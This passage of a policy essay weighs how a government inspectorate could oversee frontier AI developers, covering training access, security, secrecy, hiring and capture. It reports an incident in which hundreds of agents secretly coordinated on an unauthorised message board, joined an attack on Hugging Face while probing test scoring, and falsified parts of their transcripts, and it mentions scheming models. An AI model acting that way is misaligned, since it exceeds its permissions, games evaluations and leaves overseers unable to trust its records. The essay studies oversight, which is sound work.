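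One person found this much in three weeks, which is good evidence that close access can be useful. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's systems are now safe, because Rein examined only some of them and suspected that other weaknesses remained. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account does not mention checking whether alarms reached a suitable reviewer. The examiners at Wells Fargo failed to check something similar when they accepted that the bank was handling its hotline complaints.

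The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated it at OpenAI and describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days at the company but returned twice and spent six days there in total.

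The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The last question, which OpenAI had asked for, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or the extent of the security breach, or investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training.

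OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

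The repeated visits made a considerable difference. For the first two, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third, and Wijk and colleagues realised only then that a word they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. A resident team might have made the same mistake, but it would have had more time to discover it.

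The investigators also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They could not search the company's infrastructure themselves and had to request extra data. They estimated that nearly 10% of the relevant agent activity was missing from their transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so even the original records were not fully reliable.

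The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis, with free computing credits from OpenAI that they valued at about $400,000. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two main models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

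An inspectorate would need a safer way to search large sets of records. A rival developer's model would be more independent than the inspected company's own, but using it could expose that company's secrets. A model that the agency ran on its own computers might avoid both problems if it were good enough. People would still have to check a sample of its work.

### How far into training inspectors should look

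Supporters of close oversight disagree about how much inspectors need to know about training. On one view, inspectors would rarely be interested in the training algorithms, which are too commercially sensitive to share without a good reason. They would look at the training data only in special cases, such as suspected tampering, and would learn more about the danger from agent logs, the model's written reasoning and tests of versions without safeguards.

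Apollo Research's 2026 post *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outside assessors study in depth the later stages of training that lead up to a release. Assessors could examine checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, training environments, reward signals and example data, as well as how the developer responded to warning signs.

Apollo's main reason is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess this risk, and that outsiders should either study the training run or verify the developer's claims about it. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself.

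These views are closer than they appear. An inspector can find out whether a task rewards cheating without knowing the training algorithm, which is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights after its attempts at a task. Similarly, a bank examiner can review a bonus scheme without knowing the bank's trading formulas. The scoring rules are a harder case, because inspectors have a strong reason to see them but the rules may also be among the company's most valuable methods.

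The investigation at OpenAI supports Apollo's position. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests on the message board. The investigators could not pursue this because training was outside their scope, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. They could describe the agents' behavior but not establish whether training had caused it.

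Inspectors may not need to see everything at once to make a useful assessment. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo suggests that developers could begin by running an evaluator's tests on their own checkpoints during training, without delaying the release. Later, evaluators could inspect a sample of environments, which would reveal much less than the full collection. A thorough study would still require people with skills close to those of senior alignment researchers and access to very sensitive systems.

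The bank statute suggests a sensible compromise in which the law lets inspectors examine any part of training, but the agency's own rules require them to give a written reason before opening the most sensitive parts. An unexplained incident would be a good reason to ask for the training algorithm. Ordinary inspections should include results from several checkpoints and random samples of environments, because a problem in training may give no outward sign that would justify a special request.

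## Security and confidentiality risks

Inspectors' broad access creates new risks. A thief could use an inspector's account to reach model weights, and an inspector who changes jobs could take a developer's methods to a rival. Other parts of government could use what inspectors learn for purposes unrelated to safety. The secrecy rules meant to limit these dangers could also hide failures, including the inspectors' own, from the public.

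Developers already run the first two risks with thousands of employees and contractors, so what matters is how much an inspector adds.

### Theft of model weights

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable of stealing a developer's secrets, though criminals and dishonest insiders might also try. A spy could bribe an inspector, but stealing the inspector's password would often be easier.

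*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks of outside access into seven kinds. Someone might copy a model, tamper with it, get round its safeguards or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Sensitive material might also leak by accident, an attacker might steal a visitor's credentials, or an account might stay active after the visit ends. The framework comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts with support from Google. It covers private evaluators and leaves out government regulators, but an attacker could use a government inspector's stolen password in the same way.

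Hurel and colleagues rate several types of access against these dangers. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest, because an intruder could use it to alter the model for everyone. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Querying the model and reading test results rank lowest overall, although someone who sends enough queries can use the answers to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and base them on expert judgement and published incidents.

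This ranking suits inspectors fairly well. Alarm queues, permission records and meeting minutes do not contain the weights, and inspectors rarely need to change a model. If a test requires the weights, inspectors can watch the developer's staff run it. An inspector who cannot access the weights adds little to the risk of theft, except that logs may contain passwords or help an intruder decide where to look next.

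Frontier AI developers are already considerably exposed to security breaches. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, cite former employees who described a lax approach to security at AI developers that did not want to slow down.

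Inspectors might even reduce the risk of theft. Under the strictest of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues outline, officials would visit developers to check their security, and government hackers would try to break in. Finding one forgotten account with access to the weights could easily reduce the risk more than a handful of inspectors' accounts would increase it.

### The breach at the Comptroller of the Currency

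An inspectorate would create a new danger by collecting information about several developers in one place, because anyone who broke into the inspectorate could learn about all of them.

Hackers monitored the email of about 100 bank regulators at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for more than a year, according to The Paypers' *Hackers infiltrated 100 US bank regulators' emails for more than a year*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach* puts the number of emails at about 150,000. A Microsoft security team warned the OCC about suspicious behaviour on its network on 11 February 2025, and the next day the OCC confirmed that an intruder had been active in its systems.

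The OCC acknowledged that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used in its examinations. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to fix the "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" that had contributed to the breach. In a letter of 14 April, the OCC told bank chief executives that the intruder had used a service account with administrator privileges, a type of account normally used by software. Two months after discovering the breach, the agency was still working out what the intruder had seen. It planned to tell banks whether the breach had exposed their data, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC publishes letter with details about agency data breach* (2025).

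Other federal networks have similar weaknesses. The Stack reports that hackers broke into the Treasury, the OCC's parent department, in December 2024 by exploiting a supplier's remote-support software. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month exercise in which the federal cyber security agency's testers compromised another civilian agency's network and found possible routes into other systems.

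The intruder at the OCC got confidential bank information from the regulator without breaking into any bank. Inspectors at AI developers could limit the damage from a similar attack by leaving the raw evidence at the developer and sending their agency only the findings. However, specialists at headquarters would then find it harder to compare evidence from different companies. A developer could also alter its records before anyone checked them again, although the cryptographic commitments proposed for international inspections would reveal the change. The specialists could travel to the developer to examine the most sensitive records.

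### Leaks of trade secrets to rivals

A rival would gain much more from a developer's training methods than from its list of alarms. An inspector could sell these methods, mention them carelessly or use them in a new job. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for such leaks because the data can show how the company built the model. An inspector who studies training closely, as Apollo recommends, would therefore add more risk than one who reads incident records.

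Employees already pose the same risk. In 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres the company uses to train AI. Engineers can also legally join a competitor and take what they remember with them, because California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. Charnock and colleagues argue that, under strict enough rules, an embedded evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee. This applies to inspectors too, because Congress could bar them from working for a rival for a year or more.

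The existing rule for bank examiners bars certain senior examiners, for one year, from paid work with a bank they have supervised. This mainly guards against leniency. It would not stop an inspector from leaving to work for a competitor of the AI developer they inspected and taking confidential information with them. Preventing that would require a ban on joining the other developers.

The Trade Secrets Act offers some further protection by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. This should deter an inspector from selling a document, but it would be hard to prove that a former inspector had used a half-remembered method in a new job.

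Wills expects supervisors who deal with several developers to spread good safety practices, but some of these practices are also commercial advantages. A better way to catch models cheating during training, for instance, would probably also produce more useful models. Inspectors could tell other developers what to check, such as whether their monitors cover internal tests, and let them find their own solutions. They could pass on a developer's method only if that developer agreed.

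### What the safeguards cost

Inspectors in other fields already work under rules that limit what they can take away. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Central Bank requires banks to give its inspectors individual workstations in a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. The scope and timetable of each inspection are set in advance, and outside members of the team sign their own confidentiality agreements. In patent lawsuits in northern California, reviewers read source code on secured computers and cannot remove copies, and every visit is logged.

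On-site work is also safer than remote work in one respect, because a remote evaluator may need login details that travel over the internet, where an attacker can steal them. This is a reason to have some inspectors on site even if they would learn no more there than remotely.

Most safeguards also make inspection harder.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed devices | Copying records to an insecure computer | The developer may see what inspectors read and write |
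| Locked review room | Removing secret code or overhearing unrelated work | Inspectors spend less time among staff |
| Read-only access | Changes to a model or its records | Inspectors need the developer's help to test a live safeguard |
| Least privilege (only the access a task requires) | Wide damage from one stolen account | Inspectors must ask before following an unexpected lead |
| Activity logs | Undetected misuse of an account | The logs may reveal what inspectors suspect and who has spoken to them |
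| Vetting | Hiring people whom a rival or foreign state could exploit | Hiring takes longer and may exclude some foreign experts |
| Cooling-off period | Taking fresh secrets to a rival | Some candidates will refuse the job |

Company-managed devices and activity logs can do the most harm to an inspection because they can show the developer what an inspector is reading. If an inspector opens one engineer's messages, the developer can guess who raised a concern, and managers can prepare explanations before the inspector asks for them. The agency or an independent security officer should therefore keep the logs and release them to the developer only to investigate a suspected leak. Inspectors also need a private office for interviews, as resident inspectors at nuclear plants have, and a way to write notes that the developer cannot read.

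Limiting inspectors to the access they need, known as least privilege, is difficult because they cannot know in advance which records will matter. The examiners at Wells Fargo needed to look beyond their planned reviews, and narrow permissions would have further discouraged them from doing so. A reasonable compromise is broad read-only access to ordinary safety records, with separate approval for weights and training algorithms. The agency should decide whether to grant that approval, because a developer that could refuse would control the inspection.

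Some protections barely interfere with inspectors' work. Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful, and accounts that expire automatically. Mitch and colleagues suggest limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits would slow the copying of a model enough to give the developer time to respond, without affecting an inspector who is reading logs. The established security standards examined in the 2025 RAND study did not cover such limits, so officials would have to help develop a standard before inspectors could enforce it.

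### Use by other parts of government

Employees add little to the third risk because they do not report to the government. Officials can already obtain some company information through subpoenas, contracts and voluntary testing, but inspectors would provide it much more fully and regularly.

The agencies that test AI models may also want to use them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between model access for governments, for independent evaluators who test safety, and for cyber security researchers who use models for defence. It warns that the three have become entangled in arguments about national security. Grimm claims in *Getting frontier access* that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. The agency's director also decides which models the June 2026 order covers. If an inspector learned that an unreleased model had found serious flaws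 in widely used software, the agency might prefer to exploit them, even though repairing them would make the public safer.

Other officials would have their own uses for the information. Procurement staff could negotiate harder if they knew a developer's costs, and antitrust lawyers could search inspection records for evidence. A White House that wanted to punish a company could look for embarrassing messages.

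The Trade Secrets Act protects companies less against sharing between agencies than against leaks to rivals. It forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so a statute that let agencies share inspection records freely would remove much of the protection. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act itself. They can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information, but they may never learn of an unannounced transfer between agencies.

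An inspector who finds signs that a foreign state has stolen model weights should tell the FBI at once, so a complete ban on sharing information with other agencies would go too far. Congress could instead list the purposes for which inspectors may share information, such as stopping an imminent danger or investigating a serious crime, and exclude procurement and intelligence operations. The inspectorate would record every transfer and its reason, and an independent inspector general would check the records. These rules would make it riskier for an official to comply with an informal request from the president, though they would not stop a determined president from making one.

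### Why bank examinations are secret

American bank supervisors keep most of their work confidential. Federal regulations treat their examination reports, ratings and letters to banks as "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the agency even when a copy is in the bank's files. A bank can show it to directors and staff who need it and, on certain conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. Almost anyone else needs the agency's permission to see it, and a bank cannot publish even a good rating to reassure its customers. A bank can publish its own business records if they do not reveal the supervisor's views.

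The bank supervisors can share the material with one another. Federal law also lets a bank give supervisors legally privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice, without losing the privilege against other people.

Supporters give two main reasons for the secrecy. The first is to prevent bank runs. A bank lends out much of its customers' deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If the public learned that examiners had rated a bank poorly, customers might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered. The second is to encourage candour, since managers may be more willing to discuss a weakness if competitors and opposing lawyers will not hear about it.

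Secrecy also protects supervisors from public scrutiny. The public learned how the OCC had handled the complaints at Wells Fargo only when the agency published its review after the scandal.

### Whether the reasons apply to AI developers

The argument about bank runs does not apply to AI developers. A developer may lose customers and investors after a bad report, but it does not hold the public's savings, and losing customers does not make its models more dangerous. If customers leave an unsafe developer for a safer one, publishing the report has done some good.

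The nearest equivalent to a bank run is an attack on a known weakness. If inspectors published a flaw in a developer's security before the company had repaired it, they would help thieves exploit it. This justifies delaying publication for weeks or months. Some technical details may need to stay secret for much longer, including methods that would help other developers build dangerous models faster.

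The argument about candour is better, because developers have reason to fear lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that Capital One, a bank, hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If plaintiffs could obtain an AI developer's incident reports from inspectors, the developer would have a reason to keep them vague. Congress could remove much of this worry by giving AI developers the same protection for privileged documents that banks have.

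An AI inspectorate would not need to keep every finding secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its resident inspectors' quarterly reports. It also posts violations and penalties on its website, as Mitch and colleagues note, and plant employees can still take their concerns to the residents. Confidentiality did not make Wells Fargo's executives candid about their sales practices. These examples cannot show how much candour an AI inspectorate would lose by publishing, but they show that close inspection can work alongside regular public reports.

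Companies and their employees also need different kinds of protection. An engineer who tells an inspector about an ignored alarm probably fears their manager more than press coverage. Keeping the company's rating secret doesn't protect that engineer, who needs anonymity and a law against retaliation. An inspectorate could publish its findings and still protect its sources.

### What Congress and the public could be told

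The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. One covers examination reports by agencies that supervise financial institutions. It would not cover AI inspectors' reports, so unless Congress added a similar exemption, AI developers would start with less protection from disclosure than banks have.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information can qualify if the company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This exemption would probably cover most of the code and test results that inspectors collect. An inspector's own conclusion,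 such as a finding that nobody had read an alarm, is harder to withhold on this ground, though the agency might claim that the document was part of its internal deliberations.

Classification could hide even more, because officials could classify an inspector's findings about a model's hacking abilities, as they already do with the benchmark behind the June 2026 order. There are good reasons to keep attack instructions secret, but they don't justify hiding that a developer ignored a warning.

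The Act's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress. A committee could therefore receive full inspection reports in private and ask why officials had or had not acted. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, so the most sensitive technical details could stay at the developer, where cleared committee staff could read them.

Mitch and colleagues suggest publishing an anonymized annual report on common security weaknesses, along with the names of developers that fail to comply with the rules. The anonymized report would work better in an industry with thousands of firms. There are only about five frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a finding described, and the agency might make the report too vague to tell them much.

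The agency should regularly publish findings that name the developer, withholding only details that would expose a trade secret, a source or an unfixed security weakness. Inspectors should say whether the withheld material affects their conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for private evaluators, whose reports have already caused disputes over redaction. The agency should hear the developer's objections but make the final decision on what to withhold.

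Secrecy also makes it harder to learn whether oversight works. Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, but they could not establish which approach produced the best security because too little data was public. An AI inspectorate could reduce this problem by publishing how many serious weaknesses it found, how long developers took to fix them, and how often it learned of an incident only after the harm was done. An inspector general should investigate those cases and publish the results, because the inspectorate would otherwise decide how much the public learned about its own mistakes.

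## Whether government can hire the expertise and stay independent

An inspectorate needs staff who understand frontier models well enough to question the people who build them, and most people with that expertise work for the companies it would inspect. They are hard to hire because developers pay much more than government. The pay gap also gives inspectors a reason to stay on good terms with a developer, since they could multiply their income by joining it.

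### Staff and budgets at the two testing agencies

Congress has kept funding for CAISI, the US testing centre, at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, a figure from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same article reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI does not appear to have published a staff count, but the comparison suggests it employs a few dozen people.

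The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. On 24 October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The gap may already affect results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, though, since the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

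### What government and the developers pay

NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a CAISI job advertisement from February, offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year. The top figure is the legal maximum on the general federal pay scale. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers that closed in September, offered £65,000 to £145,000. Nearly half of the highest salary is a "technical allowance" added to normal civil service pay.

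OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees an average salary of about £791,000 in 2025 and gave them shares worth about £1.5 million per person, according to *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS based on the subsidiary's accounts. The average salary alone is more than five times the institute's top rate, although it includes managers as well as researchers. Employees cannot easily sell the shares until the company lists on a stock market.

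Anthropic's figures are similar. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, about six times CAISI's highest salary. Visa filings from 2026 show base pay for Anthropic's technical staff ranging from about $134,000 to $1.38 million before shares and bonuses, according to Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*. CAISI can match the lowest of these salaries, but it has no shares to offer.

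Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. NIST has advertised CAISI posts under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Most federal jobs are also open only to US citizens, while OpenAI and Anthropic applied for more visas for foreign researchers in 2026. The British institute considers applicants of any nationality.

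Even so, some very good people take the lower pay. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. These hires are evidence against Leicht's view that government cannot attract the talent, but they are mostly in research jobs with influence over policy. Fewer researchers may want a job reviewing another organisation's alarms.

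Politics makes hiring harder in Washington. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor left after three months. Ruling out people who have worked at a developer excludes most of those who know how developers work, but an agency that hires them has to manage the conflicts of interest created by their friendships, their shares and their hopes of going back.

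### How many inspectors the job would take

At the Federal Reserve's 2014 rate of 15 to 20 people for each of the largest banks, three to six frontier developers would need 45 to 120 inspectors.

Banks are only a rough guide to how many inspectors an AI developer would need. OpenAI has about 5,000 employees, according to Exame's *OpenAI já distribui média de US$ 1,5 milhão em ações* (2026), far fewer than the largest banks, so 20 inspectors would be a much larger presence there. But they would also have to follow what the developer's agents do, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack left 1.2 million entries on a single message board.

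The inspectors would need support from specialists, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse showed. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in nine high-risk fields by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, assumes that some tests could take up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Four central teams of 12 could cover cyber security, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft of model weights. The agency would also need lawyers, security officers and managers, perhaps one for every four technical staff.

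| | Three developers, 15 inspectors each | Six developers, 20 inspectors each |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors assigned to developers | 45 | 120 |
| Central specialists | 48 | 48 |
| Support staff | 23 | 42 |
| Total staff | 116 | 210 |
| Yearly cost at $400,000 a person | $46 million | $84 million |
| Yearly cost at $1.2 million a person | $139 million | $252 million |

The lower cost per person assumes salaries above the present ceiling, plus benefits, offices and security. The higher one is roughly what Anthropic spends, according to Hale. Neither includes computing, which could be expensive, since investigating the Hugging Face attack alone took about $400,000 of it.

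Stein and colleagues compare AI with fields such as nuclear safety and life sciences and reach a similar estimate, that a public auditor in a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and they scaled it to a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has grown since then.

If CAISI spent its entire $15 million on staff at $400,000 each, it could hire fewer than 40 people and would have nothing left for the testing it already does. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million, although he had testing and standards in mind, not resident inspectors.

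These sums are small for the industry. If each inspector cost as much as an Anthropic employee, the largest inspectorate in the table would cost the government not much more than the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend on embedded evaluation.

Finding the people is harder than finding the money, but not every inspector needs deep knowledge of frontier models. Auditors, security engineers and accident investigators could check whether staff read alarms, who approved a change in an agent's permissions, and whether managers followed their own safety plan. If a third of the assigned inspectors and all the central specialists needed deep knowledge of frontier models, the agency would have to find 63 to 88 such people. It may need more, since technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Stein and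 colleagues.

### Ways to close the skills gap

Special pay is the most direct remedy. Congress already lets the federal bank regulators set their own pay scales, and could do the same for an AI inspectorate. The British allowance roughly doubles the base pay of the most senior researchers, yet they still earn less than a fifth of OpenAI's average London salary. A government is also unlikely to match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

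Secondments bring in experts the agency could not hire permanently. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Universities and some non-profits can already lend staff to federal agencies. But a seconded inspector needs months to learn how a developer works, and may leave soon after becoming useful. Someone on loan from a developer would also be inspecting either their employer or a competitor.

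Contractors are quicker to hire than government employees, and the federal pay ceiling does not apply to them. Stein and colleagues suggest that the agency keep a pool of accredited outside experts, which would help when work surges after an incident. But firms with the right skills often want developers as clients. Accenture, for example, does business with Anthropic. Contractors also take what they learn with them when they leave, so an agency that relies on them for years may lose the ability to judge their work.

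AI tools could read far more logs than any team of people, which would save experts' time and might reduce the number of inspectors needed. Experts would still have to decide what the tools should look for and notice when they are wrong. AI tools made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, for example. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by La Nación, says an agent can make a huge mistake and still produce the right final answer, so a tool that checks only outcomes would miss the mistake.

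### Paying for inspectors with fees

Fees on the supervised companies could cover these costs without the agency having to compete for taxpayers' money each year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises and receives no regular funding from Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress decides each year how much it can spend. The OCC's arrangement protects the agency more from political pressure, but it gives elected officials less control over an agency with intrusive powers.

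Fees can weaken an overseer if the companies paying them can switch to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision competed with other regulators for institutions to supervise. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2007. Another lender, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue. Both lenders made large numbers of bad loans, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

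If Congress created a single supervisor funded by a compulsory levy, an AI developer could not choose a different supervisor or withhold its funding, as it can withhold an evaluator's next contract. But with only three developers paying the levy, one might supply half the budget, and inspectors might hesitate to recommend anything that could drive it out of business. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the total levy first and then dividing it among the companies according to their spending on AI, so that if one company shrank, the others would make up the difference. A reserve would cover the shortfall if a company suddenly failed.

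### How inspectors become too close to companies

Capture takes two forms. In material capture, an inspector goes easy on a company because of a personal reward, such as the prospect of a well-paid job there. In cultural capture, an inspector works beside the company's staff every day, admires what they do, and comes to share the company's outlook. Even an honest inspector who would turn down the job can come to find the company's explanations sensible in this way.

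Influence from colleagues and financial conflicts of interest are both serious risks for inspectors at AI developers. An inspector on a government salary would work beside people who earn several times as much and whom the whole field respects. Inspectors who used to work at a developer may also hold shares they cannot easily sell. Federal law generally bars officials from work that affects their own investments, so a recruit from OpenAI might have to stay away from the company they know best.

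The best-known evidence of cultural capture comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up and sought consensus at the expense of clear findings. Some of the people he interviewed thought that supervisors stationed at banks deferred too much to those banks. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

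Beim relied on people's recollections after a disaster, and he had no comparison group of supervisors who worked off site. His findings also suggest that the New York Fed's own hierarchy caused much of the failure. Examiners who learn that managers will soften their findings may stop reporting them, even if they have no sympathy for the bank.

Ten years later, *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the OCC had policies to limit capture but also weaknesses in how it documented supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. The GAO did not measure how often examiners had been too lenient. Documentation matters because, without a record of why a manager dropped a finding, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the decision was a good judgement or a favour.

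### Whether the revolving door makes overseers lenient

Research does not clearly show that the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the companies it oversees, makes the agency more lenient.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left when enforcement was intense. If they earned jobs at banks by being lenient, more should have moved there when enforcement was weak. The researchers think the pattern fits a "schooling" explanation, in which banks want people who understand the rules and know how regulators apply them.

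Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of financial firms' risk fell after the firms hired former regulators. This suggests that the firms hired them at least partly for their expertise in managing risk. On this evidence, an AI inspector who joined a developer might make it safer.

By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. The additional patents seemed to be of lower quality.

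The patent study may be a closer guide to embedded inspectors than the two banking studies. Patent examiners make many individual decisions that few people check, and inspectors would do the same when deciding, for example, whether an odd result deserves another week of work. The banking studies measure enforcement across states and the risk of whole firms, so they might miss favours that small. Unlike a patent examiner, however, an AI inspector would have only a few possible employers, and the agency would supervise all of them. An inspector who hoped to join one developer could please it by being lenient there or hard on its rival.

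Lucca and colleagues also found that more regulators leave for the private sector during booms, and that better-educated regulators have tended to stay for less time. An AI inspectorate that opened during the present boom would probably have trouble keeping its staff, even if none of them ever favoured the companies they inspected.

### Which remedies suit a field with so few employers

Wills lists remedies that other supervisors have tried or considered. Most of them cost the agency some expertise, which it can hardly spare.

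He suggests moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years, and the nuclear regulator sets a limit of seven. Either would be too long for AI, where a developer's models and methods can change completely in two or three years. Shorter postings would lose less knowledge than at a bank, because much of what inspectors learn about an AI developer goes out of date anyway. The agency could replace half of each team at a time, so that somebody always knows where the records are. Inspectors who move to a rival developer would still know the first one's secrets and would need to keep them confidential.

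Moving inspectors' work off site reduces the daily contact that produces cultural capture, but it also means inspectors miss the remarks and habits that nobody records. As a compromise, resident inspectors could gather the evidence while colleagues at the agency's own offices decide how serious a problem is. Those colleagues would be less likely to know or like the engineer responsible.

A cooling-off period is the most effective safeguard against material capture, but it also harms recruitment the most. Wills mentions a period of several years. For a bank examiner, this closes off some employers, but an AI inspector barred from every frontier developer would lose access to nearly all the best-paid jobs in the field while their technical skills became outdated. Many candidates would refuse the job on those terms, especially anyone planning a two-year tour of duty.

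A one-year ban would be more realistic, particularly if the agency kept paying the inspector's salary. Paying 20 leavers $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. They could teach or work at a non-profit during the ban. It should cover all the supervised developers, because if inspectors were barred only from the developer they had inspected, a rival could still reward them with a job for having been hard on it.

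Cross-firm reviews, in which one team examines the same subject at every developer, fit AI best. A team might compare how long each company takes to respond to a serious alarm. If one developer takes three days and the others take an hour, the inspectors embedded there will struggle to defend the delay as normal. There are so few companies that the team could visit them all, and its members would learn more by comparing them. However, these reviews would leave less time for in-depth work at each developer and concentrate more secrets in one team.

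Overlapping agencies make capture harder because a company has to win over more than one overseer. At Wells Fargo, for example, the OCC ordered major changes only after the city of Los Angeles sued the bank. But two federal inspectorates would compete for the same 60 to 90 experts and might spend much of their time arguing over who was in charge. It would be cheaper to let state regulators and private evaluators challenge a single federal inspectorate. The British institute could also review some of the inspectorate's work, since it already has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing.

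Wills also suggests recruiting people with varied backgrounds and appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the team's conclusion. Hiring from outside AI widens the pool of candidates and makes shared assumptions less likely, but these recruits need longer to learn the technology. A devil's advocate takes little more than one person's time. If a team was about to accept that a rise in alarms came from better monitoring software, the devil's advocate would have to argue that the agents were behaving worse and say what evidence would settle the question.

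Hiring expert, independent inspectors does not help if managers ignore their dissent. After the Beim report, the New York Fed recruited more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed after seven months. She said she was dismissed for refusing to change her finding that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and she later released recordings she had secretly made of meetings with her superiors. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. An AI inspectorate could at least keep every written dissent on file and have an inspector general read those that managers rejected.

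### When inspectors are too strict

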